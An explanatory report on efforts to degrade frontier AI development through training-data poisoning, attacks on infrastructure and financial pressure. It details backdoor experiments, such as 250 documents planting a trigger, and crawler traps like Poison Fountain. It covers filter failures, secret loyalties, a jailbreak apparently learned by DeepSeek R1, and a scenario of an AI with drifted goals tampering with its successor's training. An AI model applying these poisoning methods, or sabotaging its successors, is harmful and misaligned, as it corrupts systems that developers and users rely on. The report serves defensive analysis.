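# Deliberate campaigns to degrade frontier AI development: data poisoning, attacks on infrastructure and financial pressure

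## What it means to degrade AI development

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. They write text and computer code, answer questions and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. Only a handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have the means to train them, and these companies are known as frontier developers. Their opponents range from citizens who fear the technology to governments hostile to the countries where the developers are based. Some opponents have tried to make the models worse, delay them or make them more expensive to build by corrupting the data that models learn from, damaging the facilities and companies that produce them, and putting financial pressure on the developers. Both lawful actions, such as boycotts, and crimes, such as arson, can hold a developer back. Whether they do depends first on how developers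 build a model.

### How developers build a frontier model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-commissioned scientific review, divides AI development into six stages that overlap in practice. In the first stage, developers collect an immense amount of data from across the internet, then clean it by filtering out duplicates and harmful material and adjusting the balance of topics and languages. Careful developers also record the data's provenance, meaning where each item came from and whether anyone has changed it.

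The next stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict billions or trillions of examples as the training software adjusts its weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. A run takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. During the run, engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, so they can restart from an earlier point if something goes wrong.

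The result, a base model, has broad knowledge but is not yet a useful assistant. Post-training makes it one, using smaller and mostly private datasets. Developers train the model further on examples of good work in a given domain, or reward it for outputs that people prefer or that a computer can check, such as a correct answer in mathematics. This stage needs less computing power than pretraining. It also needs a lot of human labour, though artificially generated data is reducing the amount. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specifications.

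Developers then build a product around the model, adding a chat interface, content filters and often web access. They release it through their own servers or as weights that anyone can download. After release, they train the model further on user feedback and connect it to databases of recent facts. Looking up a web page when a user asks a question is called retrieval, and a false page retrieved this way can make the answer wrong without changing the trained model.

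Frontier AI development depends on data, computing facilities, people and suppliers, and capital. *The Invisible Backbone*, a 2026 paper from the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes an industry of model developers, data centres, chip designers and manufacturers, and the platforms that deliver AI to customers. That industry in turn depends on electricity, communications, water, transport and finance. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Citing the filing, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had raised $141 billion, still held $131 billion of it, and had committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. Those commitments are about six times its cash in hand, so the company can meet them only if revenue or new investment keeps arriving.

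### Sabotage, subversion and the kinds of poisoning

Security specialists divide harm to computer systems into breaches of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) give an AI example of each in *AI Integrity*, a report for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. A thief who copies a model's weights breaches confidentiality. Someone who plants a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when a particular cue is present, breaches integrity, which requires that nobody has altered the system secretly or without permission. An attacker who floods a data centre with traffic until it stops responding breaches availability. Banerjee and Aarne think the market already protects availability well, because an outage immediately costs a company revenue, while companies and governments pay too little attention to integrity. Theft may reduce a developer's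 lead, but the stolen model still works as well as before, so degradation is mainly a matter of integrity and availability.

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on integrity by the attacker's goal. In model sabotage, the attacker wants the model to be less intelligent, less able to act on its own, less aware of its situation, or more wasteful of computing power. In model subversion, the attacker wants a model that seems normal but serves the attacker. The mildest form of subversion is a consistent political slant, which evaluators can find by asking many political questions. Backdoors are harder to find because they can stay inactive during testing. The most serious form is a secret loyalty, where the model serves someone's interests across many situations without needing a cue.

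Banerjee and Aarne think that current models cannot scheme in this way for an attacker. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, reports that researchers can already train proof-of-concept loyalties into downloadable models, and that tests that look only at a model's outputs miss them. The disagreement is partly over definitions. The position paper counts a model as secretly loyal if its outputs advance an undisclosed party's interests, whereas Banerjee and Aarne mean a model that plans and adapts on that party's behalf.

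A saboteur wants the victim's model to fail, whereas a subverter needs it to succeed, because a hidden behaviour is worth little in a product that nobody uses. Failure is easier to notice than a hidden behaviour, and Banerjee and Aarne expect ordinary benchmarks and performance monitoring to catch most sabotage. Banerjee was a little less sure in an earlier essay, because an attack might hurt real work without lowering benchmark scores, and a developer who does see a drop may struggle to find the cause.

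Both aims can make use of data poisoning, which means putting material into a model's training data in order to harm or change the resulting model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the standard classification, and in its current edition Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, distinguish three main effects:

- General degradation lowers the model's performance on everything it does, with no trigger. In an early case, from 2008, researchers poisoned a spam filter so that it blocked more legitimate mail.
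- Targeted poisoning changes the model's output on a small number of chosen inputs and leaves the rest alone.
- Backdoor poisoning teaches the model a behaviour that stays hidden until the trigger appears.

Evidence about one kind of poisoning does not carry over to the others. In a well-known experiment, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, but this does not mean that 250 documents could make a model worse at everything. The kind of poisoning also does not determine the attacker's aim. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) includes, among attacks on quality, a backdoor used for sabotage, which makes a model answer certain phrases with nonsense so that users get no help on those topics.

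Sources classify general degradation differently, which can mislead a reader who moves between them. Vassilev and colleagues class it as a loss of availability, because a model too poor to use is effectively unavailable. Banerjee and Aarne class it as a loss of integrity, because someone has tampered with the model. They agree on what happens and that general degradation usually shows up in standard measurements.

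Much pretraining data comes from the public web, where outsiders can try to poison it, but they do not control which pages a developer collects, which of those pages survive filtering, or how the remaining ones affect the model. Post-training data is mostly private, so an attacker generally needs someone inside the company to corrupt it, and that person can see how the filters work.

### Who might act, and why

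Banerjee and Aarne rank states first among the actors who might attack the integrity of an AI system, whether to sabotage or to subvert it. States have the money, skilled teams and strategic motive, and they have carried out comparable attacks before. The Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, and the Triton malware targeted industrial control systems. Fear of exposure holds states back, since an attack on another country's companies invites retaliation. Even states have limited stocks of undisclosed software flaws to exploit, and may not want to use them on a lesser target.

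Insiders are the next most likely attackers, rated moderately likely. They may be recruits of a foreign service, people acting on conviction, or employees with a grievance. The prospect of prosecution deters them, but they already have legitimate access and know where monitoring is weak. Banerjee and Aarne also count senior executives as insiders. Executives can often override security controls, but they would more plausibly want a model loyal to them than a broken one.

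In their judgement, terrorist organisations are also moderately likely to try but less likely to succeed, because small budgets and modest skills would limit them to crude poisoning of public data. The fourth actor on their list is an AI system whose goals have drifted from its developer's and which tampers with the training of its successor. They treat this as a near-future danger.

They leave profit-seeking criminals off the list because tampering with a model takes a lot of skill and earns little compared with stealing the weights, stealing data or holding a company's files to ransom. They consider a scheme in which a criminal biases the models that financial firms consult and trades on the result, but reject it as too unpredictable and too exposed to market regulators. The argument is convincing for poisoning but weaker for attacks on availability, since ransomware, one of the more profitable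 alternatives they mention, works by putting systems out of action.

This ranking is a judgement about motives and means, supported by very few cases. The report's main real-world example is a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator. According to the report, Pliny placed text in public code repositories, which gave DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, a weakness that let users bypass its safety restrictions. In an earlier essay, Banerjee describes a similar weakness in Grok 4 but calls it unintentional, and says he knew of no evidence that Pliny had been secretly poisoning repositories. In both accounts, one person loosened a model's restrictions without making the model less capable.

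Banerjee and Aarne are sceptical about sabotage for now, because they see no urgent race between the United States and China towards human-level AI and do not think AI is yet central to developing weapons. Once it is, they expect states to attack it as they have attacked other military technology. Their point about weapons is already somewhat weaker. ARI describes AI tools that supplied real-time targeting to American forces in Iran, and in March 2026 Iran struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Using AI in war differs from designing weapons with it, but an adversary may not care much about the difference.

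Two further groups fall outside the ranking. One is commercial rivals, which have an obvious motive, but the conduct ARI documents is copying. In April 2026, the White House science office accused foreign actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to imitate American models by querying them. A company that depends on copying a competitor's model has little reason to degrade it.

Protest movements have a different motive, which developers have partly supplied. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic tells investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Someone who believes that may conclude that slowing the work is a public duty. Most people who reach that conclusion march, sue, lobby or cancel subscriptions. A few go further. Poison Fountain, for example, is a public campaign to feed corrupted text to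 crawlers, the programs that automatically collect web pages.

### Lawful opposition and sabotage

Sabotage differs from lawful opposition in its method, not in the strength of the motive or the size of the damage. Lawful opponents try to persuade voters, judges, customers, investors and legislators, who remain free to refuse them. Saboteurs damage, disable or secretly alter what belongs to someone else. A successful lawsuit is lawful opposition, even though it could cost a developer far more than a cut cable. Similarly, an engineer who resigns in protest may set a project back by months without sabotaging it, while a colleague who stays and secretly corrupts the training data commits sabotage even if the effect is trivial.

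The hard cases are on the web. Site owners are ordinarily entitled to withhold their content by blocking crawlers. But an owner who serves crawlers deliberately false text is using their own property to try to damage a product, and people disagree about whether that is self-defence or an attack.

### What would count as success

An attempt to degrade AI development can make a model worse, more expensive, or late. Developers can often trade one of these harms for another. If engineers find that a training run has gone bad, they can return to a checkpoint from before the damage and train again, which avoids the loss of quality but adds computing costs and some weeks of delay. A setback that cost $1 billion would use up less than 1% of Anthropic's cash. Damage that nobody notices until after release is worse for the developer.

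The threat of an attack can also degrade AI development, even if no attack succeeds, because the defences against it have side effects. Filters strict enough to catch poisoned text also remove good text, and Banerjee and Aarne point out that even fairly good filters will therefore make the model somewhat less capable. They make a similar point about security controls inside the company, which slow down everyone who works under them.

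Harm to one developer is a poor guide to harm to the field. One measure of the field's progress is the date on which anyone first builds a model of a given ability. If the leading developer is *g* months ahead of its nearest rival, an attack that delays the leader by *d* months postpones that date by *d* or *g*, whichever is smaller. A six-month setback to a company with a three-month lead therefore delays the field by three months, while the same setback to the company in second place does not delay it at all.

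This assumes that the rival's own schedule stays the same, but it may speed up, because customers, staff and investment can move from the damaged company to its competitors. Copying also keeps the gap small. In distillation, developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites work that did this with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so it cannot advance the frontier, and a field that relied on one leader's outputs would be set back by losing that leader. But developers keep the abilities they have already copied, whatever happens to the original developer.

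Anthropic's own position rests on similar reasoning. By Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the company will not slow its work alone because it thinks a slowdown is useful only if the whole industry takes part, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to build AI that speeds up AI research. Critics of sabotage can likewise argue that an attack on one company may do little more than determine which of its rivals leads.

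An attack could affect more than one developer if it damages something they share. ARI notes that the few companies behind today's leading models train on substantially overlapping data, much of it from the public web. Corrupted text there could in principle reach several of them at once, although each collects and filters its data separately.

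## How text from the open web gets into training data

Developers gather web text with their own crawlers and from public archives, chiefly Common Crawl, a non-profit collection of copied pages that adds a new crawl roughly every month. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which covers a model released in September 2026, lists text from Common Crawl and pages that OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, collected up to May. Developers discard most of what crawlers copy before training.

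### From web page to training run

Site owners decide what their pages contain and whether to turn crawlers away, usually with a robots.txt file that lists what crawlers should not fetch. OpenAI says its crawler, GPTBot, respects these files, and Anthropic says the same of its ClaudeBot. But owners cannot make a crawler visit, and AI companies do not publish what their crawlers fetch or keep. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) therefore used Common Crawl, whose records are open, to check eight addresses that Reddit users had named as serving machine-generated text to crawlers. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents of such text from three of the addresses. It stored none from the other five, in one case because the site blocked AI crawlers.

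Software then extracts the main text of each page and drops menus and other clutter. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* tracks reader comments through this step and later ones. The researchers swapped false comments into stored copies of pages, without posting anything on real sites, and 71.9% of the comments survived extraction. Advertisements, which outsiders can also place on other people's sites, did not survive because Common Crawl saves a page before its advertisements load.

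Next, developers remove duplicate and nearly identical pages, so an outsider gains little by copying the same text many times. One home-made crawler trap in Zhang and colleagues' sample reused a small pool of pages under many addresses, and its 179 stored copies contained 55 distinct documents.

Quality filtering removes far more. Simple rules reject pages that are too short, too repetitive or full of symbols. A language filter keeps only pages in, say, English. A classifier, a small model trained to recognise good pages, then scores what remains. In the comment study, 28.8% of pages with false text passed the rules, 40.4% of those passed the language filter and 47.1% of those passed the classifier, leaving 5.5% of the total. Pages with their original comments passed at 7.2%, so the false text made little difference. Outsiders can study the filters that open projects publish, but not those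 that frontier developers keep private.

Finally, developers decide how much of each source to use. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a technical report on a mid-sized model, describes a mixture of web pages, code, PDF documents and synthetic (AI-generated) data totalling 20.7 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Developers often train several times on sources they trust and use only part of the rest, so a model may train on a false page more than once or never. A source's share can vary widely between datasets. English Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model, but only 1.5% of the Pile, a later dataset. Outsiders rarely know the proportions for a frontier model.

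For comments, the researchers combined the measured steps into one estimate. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl, which gives:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

About 0.13% of crawled pages could carry an outsider's comment into the training set. The researchers compare this with Wikipedia, which makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training dataset. The comparison favors the attacker because it assumes that someone tries every page with a comment section and gets past any bot protection, which the researchers did not test. It also compares a share of crawled pages with a share of a finished dataset, and counts a comment of about 40 words as a whole document.

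These figures help explain why Banerjee and Aarne call outside poisoning of pretraining data relatively easy, but also "spray and pray". Anyone can post text, but most of it never reaches the training data, and the rest may have no effect. Feedback is also slow and ambiguous. GPTBot stopped collecting data for GPT-6 Astra about four months before OpenAI released the model. If a model behaves normally, the attacker cannot tell whether a filter removed the text, the developer left out the source, or training on the text had no effect. A bigger campaign is more likely to get some text into the data, but is also easier to notice.

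### The weaknesses found in 2023

Attackers have to guess much less when a dataset's makers publish in advance what they will collect. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) identified two such weaknesses.

Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, because storing the images themselves would be expensive and could raise privacy and copyright problems. Each user downloads the images separately, sometimes years later. By then some of the domain names have lapsed, and anyone who buys them can serve different pictures from the same addresses. Researchers estimated that in 2023 an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its 400 million captioned images, for about $60.

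To see whether anyone would have been affected, the researchers bought some lapsed domains, returned error messages instead of pictures, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have corrupted. They also tested targeted poisoning, rather than general degradation, by replacing 1,000 images in a private copy of LAION-400M and training a model on it. The model misclassified a chosen image 60% of the time.

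The second weakness concerned Wikipedia, which publishes scheduled snapshots of the whole encyclopedia for download. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but a false edit that is live when a snapshot is taken stays in that copy permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have altered 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot if there were no other obstacles. They thought editing limits and bans would keep anyone from reaching that figure, and they made no edits themselves.

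They also looked for signs that someone had already exploited lapsed domains, and found none. The one suspicious domain in an older dataset belonged to a speculator who was using it to show advertisements.

After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, the maintainers of six datasets added hashes, short codes that reveal whether a file has changed. The researchers also added a hash check to the most popular download tool. But three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper still had no hashes. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the second weakness. The researchers suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot for a day before release so that trusted editors could undo vandalism.

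Text from Common Crawl is less exposed to the first weakness because the archive stores the pages themselves. But it stores false pages along with true ones. Carlini and colleagues considered this general problem harder to solve, because there is no trusted copy of the web to compare a page with and no editor to check it.

### What the defences catch and what they cost

A hash is computed from a file's contents, and almost any change to the file changes the hash. The dataset's maker publishes the hash of each item, and the user's software discards any download that does not match. This catches changes made after the maker indexed the item, but not poison that was already there. It also rejects harmless changes, such as resizing. Of the 3.3 million images in an older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a strict check would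 have discarded 1.8 million available images. Looser hashes that ignore small changes would keep more of them, but Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers can defeat such hashes.

Provenance records list each document's web address and date. Once someone has found a problem, engineers can use them to find everything that came from a bad site, but the records do not detect poison by themselves. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to also log every filter and change they apply, and to record which model produced each piece of synthetic data. They think the extra work keeps companies from adopting many such measures.

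Someone still has to identify the bad sites. Zhang and colleagues suggest watching the forums where campaigners announce their tools, since all three of the sources that Common Crawl had copied came from public posts. This would miss attackers who don't announce their tools.

Developers also judge pages by the reputation of their source. OpenAI (2025) says it excludes websites known for spam, illegal content or harmful material. Such lists are easy to apply, but they do not help when a stranger adds false text to a respectable site. One proposal in the comment study is to handle readers' comments separately from the main text and give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in. Doing so would also lose some useful discussion. Carlini and colleagues consider any general list of trustworthy domains ad hoc and warn, citing earlier work, that careless filtering can erase the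 experiences of marginalised groups.

Of these defences, only content filtering could catch a false page from an unknown source on the first encounter, and it has performed poorly in tests. Zhang and colleagues collected text and code that the Poison Fountain campaign serves to crawlers. They checked a sample by hand and found errors, such as invented facts and broken logic, in 69.6% of the text documents and 66.5% of the code documents. They then ran the material through four public filtering systems.

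The code filter passed 93.6% of the Poison Fountain code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from the code-sharing site GitHub. Of the Poison Fountain code that passed, 65.2% was faulty, almost the same share as before filtering. The test assumed that the code was already in public repositories, where code datasets get their material.

The three text filters gave very different results:

| Material | Passed FineWeb | Passed C4 | Passed DCLM |
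|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

The DCLM filter stopped nearly all of the poisoned text, but also nearly all of the genuine documentation. The FineWeb filter let through a larger share of the poisoned text than of the genuine documentation. Unfiltered pages did badly partly because most were not in English. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the filters respond to a document's form and do not check whether it is correct. They found much the same with poisoned examples from three earlier experiments, which passed at rates within 6.4 percentage points of clean versions.

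The measured rates also fit what happened to a real dataset. Two crawls from 2025 contained 36 pages from Nepenthes, a program that traps crawlers by serving them endless linked pages of generated text. Zhang and colleagues searched the parts of FineWeb built from those crawls, more than 443 million documents, and found one of the 36. Their reconstruction of the filter had passed 3% of such pages, so about one of the 36 would be expected to get through.

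Private filters may do better. The JoyAI-LLM Flash team, for example, trained language models to score documents on factual accuracy as well as style. But checking facts automatically is difficult. Zhang and colleagues asked six language models to find the errors in the Poison Fountain sample, and the models' agreement with the human reviewers ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement. The reviewers' agreement with one another was 0.92.

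Even an excellent filter has limits at this scale. Banerjee and Aarne consider a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text. An attacker would have to plant a thousand times as much to get the same amount through, but for a backdoor that needs only a few hundred documents, that would still be less than 0.0003% of a training set of 100 trillion tokens. Their calculation assumes that each poisoned document has an independent chance of getting through. Documents from one campaign tend to resemble each other, so a real filter might catch nearly all of them or hardly any. The calculation also assumes that the filter never rejects good text. If it wrongly rejected 1%, the developer would lose about a trillion tokens.

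Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping filters secret so that attackers cannot practise against them. They also suggest dividing the work between teams so that few employees know the whole system, although they admit this may produce worse filters. Projects that publish their data and tools for others to study cannot use this defence.

### Licensed and synthetic data

Developers could reduce their exposure by relying less on the web, and they now report many other sources. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists non-public data from partners, conversations from products such as ChatGPT (subject to users' privacy settings), and examples made with experienced professionals. It also used synthetic data from the earlier models GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. OpenAI says on a help page that it "increasingly" uses synthetic data.

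Other developers give less detail. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* quotes Google as using "most of these industry methods" to acquire data, and scores the company zero on that question. Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* found that Anthropic, Mistral and xAI described their data only in general prose, as a mixture of public, licensed and in-house material.

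Outsiders cannot tell from such statements how far the shift has gone. The European Union requires developers to publish summaries on a standard form, but Maynard points out that developers only have to report whether they used a source, not how much, and that nobody audits the answers. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gives the summaries mostly C grades for transparency. The vagueness hinders public scrutiny, though it also leaves attackers uncertain. The summaries do show that the public web is still in use. OpenAI named Common Crawl as a source for both GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra.

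Licensed data comes from a known supplier under contract, so a stranger cannot get text into it just by posting it online for a crawler to find. But the developer depends on the supplier's security and honesty, as it does with contractors who make data. Banerjee and Aarne want suppliers to provide records of who has handled the data, but say that researchers still need to work out how to do this. User conversations are less protected because anyone with an account can contribute to them.

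A common way to make synthetic data is to have a model rewrite web pages into cleaner training text, which can remove some poison. The comment study found that rewriting removed the signal from text designed to make a model produce nonsense, but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims in text designed to change a model's beliefs.

Training on model-written data also makes the new model depend on the model that wrote it. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a compromised model could pass hidden behaviour to its successors. A model can even pass on a trait through data that has no visible connection with that trait, an effect called subliminal learning, but only if both models derive from the same base model. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is not a modification of an earlier model, which suggests that it would not pick up traits in this way from the three GPT-5 models OpenAI names. OpenAI also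 used specialised internal models to generate data, and does not say which base models those came from.

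## Planting hidden behaviour with a small number of documents

Poisoned text that gets past a developer's filters has no effect unless there is enough of it to change what the model learns. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that planting a backdoor took nearly the same number of documents for models of all sizes tested, up to 13 billion parameters. In their main experiment, 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor at every size. Researchers had previously assumed that the number needed grew with the training set, which would make the largest models the hardest to attack.

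### Earlier experiments

Small numbers of poisoned examples had already worked in post-training. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), Alexander Wan and colleagues poisoned some of the examples used to teach a model called T5 to follow instructions. About 100 were enough to make the model treat a word or phrase of their choice as negative. But post-training datasets are small, so 100 examples can be a noticeable share of one.

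Yiming Zhang and colleagues moved the attack to pretraining in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024). They planted several hidden behaviours in models of up to 7 billion parameters by poisoning 0.1% of the training data. One was a "denial-of-service" backdoor, which makes a model produce gibberish when the trigger appears in its input. This backdoor survived two common forms of post-training, but one that made models comply with harmful requests mostly did not.

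Even a fixed share as small as 0.1% becomes a great deal of text as datasets grow. Zhang's team also gave every model the same amount of data, whereas developers normally give larger models more. Their results therefore could not show whether the extra clean text would dilute the poison.

There was also some evidence that larger models are easier to poison. According to Banerjee and Aarne, Dillon Bowen and colleagues tested 24 models in *Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) and found that larger ones learned harmful behaviour from a little poisoned data more quickly than smaller ones. So a larger model might learn more from each poisoned document, but it would also be trained on far more clean text, and nobody had measured which effect was stronger.

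### The 250-document experiment

Souly and colleagues, who work mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio earlier research had recommended for making the best use of a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, which made eight combinations of model size and dataset size. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data, and they trained every version three times with different random seeds (8 × 3 × 3 = 72).

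They used the denial-of-service backdoor because they could measure it during pretraining, without first turning each model into an assistant. The measure was perplexity, which expresses how unpredictable a passage is to a language model. If the model gives the *N* tokens of a passage the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, and so on up to *p*ₙ, then:

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*)

If every token had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. Ordinary prose scores low because each word is fairly predictable from the ones before, while random tokens score very high. The researchers had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the results. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack because the text was noticeably worse at that level.

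The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250 or 500. With 250, perplexity had risen by more than 200 at every model size by the end of training. Models of different sizes acquired the backdoor at similar points in their training, after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents. Halving or doubling the amount of clean data made little difference.

The poisoned documents averaged about 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The largest model had 13 billion parameters and trained on 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of its training data. For the smallest model, which trained on 12 billion tokens, the share was 0.0035%. The last column of the table shows how many documents of the same length would make up 0.1% of the training data, the share used in the 2024 experiments.

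| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

The same 250 poisoned documents were enough for both the smallest and the largest model. Under the old assumption that success depends on a constant percentage of the training data, the largest model would have needed about 22 times as many as the smallest. Developers would then have gained protection by collecting more data. But a bigger dataset gives outsiders more places to put their text, while the amount they need stays about the same. Souly and colleagues conclude that these attacks become easier as models grow.

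Part of the explanation may be that larger models learn from fewer examples. The rarity of the trigger in ordinary text probably matters too, because a model can train on billions of clean pages without any of them contradicting what it learned from the poisoned ones.

The researchers checked the pattern with other behaviours and kinds of training. They took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. They also tested fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. They used it to plant a backdoor that made Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data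 from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the result.

The researchers also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages. Whether they used 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 training examples, the backdoor reached an 80% success rate with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. A formula they fitted to these results implies that a hundredfold increase in clean data raises the number of poisoned examples needed by only about five. They warn that other formulas would fit about as well, so this one only describes their tests.

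The number of poisoned examples needed for GPT-3.5 Turbo also varied from 20 to 90 depending on the learning rate, which sets how strongly each example alters the model. "Near-constant" therefore means that the number changes little as clean data is added, if other conditions stay the same. The figure of 250 may not apply to other models or behaviours.

### Limits and later tests

The backdoor in the main experiment was very simple. It only made the model produce gibberish, and a user who never typed the trigger would have noticed nothing. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model complicated behaviour, such as stealing data.

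The largest model in the experiment had 13 billion parameters, also far fewer than today's frontier models, which have hundreds of billions or trillions. Banerjee and Aarne take the result to suggest that a small number of samples can poison models "of any size", which goes beyond the evidence. The trend across the tested sizes is a good reason to test larger models, but it cannot establish how many documents it would take to poison one.

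A backdoor planted in pretraining may not survive until the product reaches users. When Souly and colleagues kept training the Pythia model on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened. They also imitated safety training by teaching the models to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and the same kind of training cut it almost to zero in Pythia. The test favoured the defence because the researchers knew which behaviour they wanted to remove. They did not put the gibberish backdoor through post-training.

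In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere found that backdoors could survive safety training, especially in larger models. But they had inserted the backdoors by fine-tuning rather than through pretraining data.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor during pretraining that made models run a command chosen by the attacker. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used clean data to turn them into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the backdoor survived all three stages of post-training. The researchers gave each agent 32 attempts at every test prompt and counted the attack as successful if the command appeared at least once. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the attack succeeded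 on 13.1% of prompts for the smallest agent, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. With the other kind, it succeeded on only 10.5% of prompts for the largest agent.

This is stronger evidence of danger than producing gibberish, since a command can do damage on a user's machine. But the attack used far more poison, about 500,000 documents at a rate of 0.1%. When Hu and colleagues reduced that to 2,500 documents, in single runs with the less effective trigger, the success rate fell from 20.0% to 1.4%. The backdoor was still present, because the agent never produced the command on the same tasks without the trigger. However, it was far less reliable than the backdoor in the 2025 experiment, which used a tenth as many documents. The two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but they fit the idea that complex behaviour takes more poison if it has to survive post-training.

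Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, because attack success rose with model size throughout their tests. They are extrapolating from models of up to 4 billion parameters. All three sizes also trained on the same amount of data, so the experiment tested the effect of model size without the extra clean text that larger models normally train on.

Several studies from 2026 have tested how the number of poisoned examples affects backdoors planted during fine-tuning. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, using a backdoor designed to make the model secretly call outside software. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. This supports the central claim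 of Souly and colleagues, although the number required was very different and the amount of clean data varied only fourfold.

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where a small set of poisoned examples failed to plant a backdoor by itself but succeeded once mixed with clean examples of the same task. Their explanation is that the poisoned examples alone do not show whether the model should always behave badly or only when the trigger is present, and the clean examples resolve this ambiguity. In such cases, clean data does not dilute the poison, and a reviewer who judges examples one at a time will underestimate the combined effect of the dataset.

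*ToxScreen* (2026) compares backdoors in models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and finds no regular relationship between a model's size and how well a backdoor works. A backdoor that made models misclassify text worked well at most sizes, including 70 billion, but succeeded only 2% to 15% of the time in an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama. The same model was the easiest to train to stop refusing harmful requests. A backdoor that changed the sentiment of answers worked at several smaller sizes but failed at 7 billion and 70 billion.

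None of these later studies repeats the 2025 pretraining experiment on larger models. They support the view that the percentage of training data that is poisoned is the wrong measure of risk, but they do not show how many poisoned documents it would take to compromise a frontier model.

### The DeepSeek R1 case

One reported case comes from outside the laboratory. The security researcher Pliny the Liberator keeps a public GitHub repository of jailbreaks, texts that get models to ignore their safety restrictions. The repository covered more than 25 models by early 2025. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) reported in *Poison in the Pipeline* that a particular request made DeepSeek R1 drop its restrictions. The request worked without an internet connection, so R1 could not have looked up the jailbreaks while answering. They concluded that R1 had learned the jailbreaks in training.

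They add that the timing fits a prediction from July 2024, when Dominick Romano, who hosts online discussions about AI, said that malicious text placed in public data would take about six months to affect new models. Figueroa drew attention to the R1 result in January 2025.

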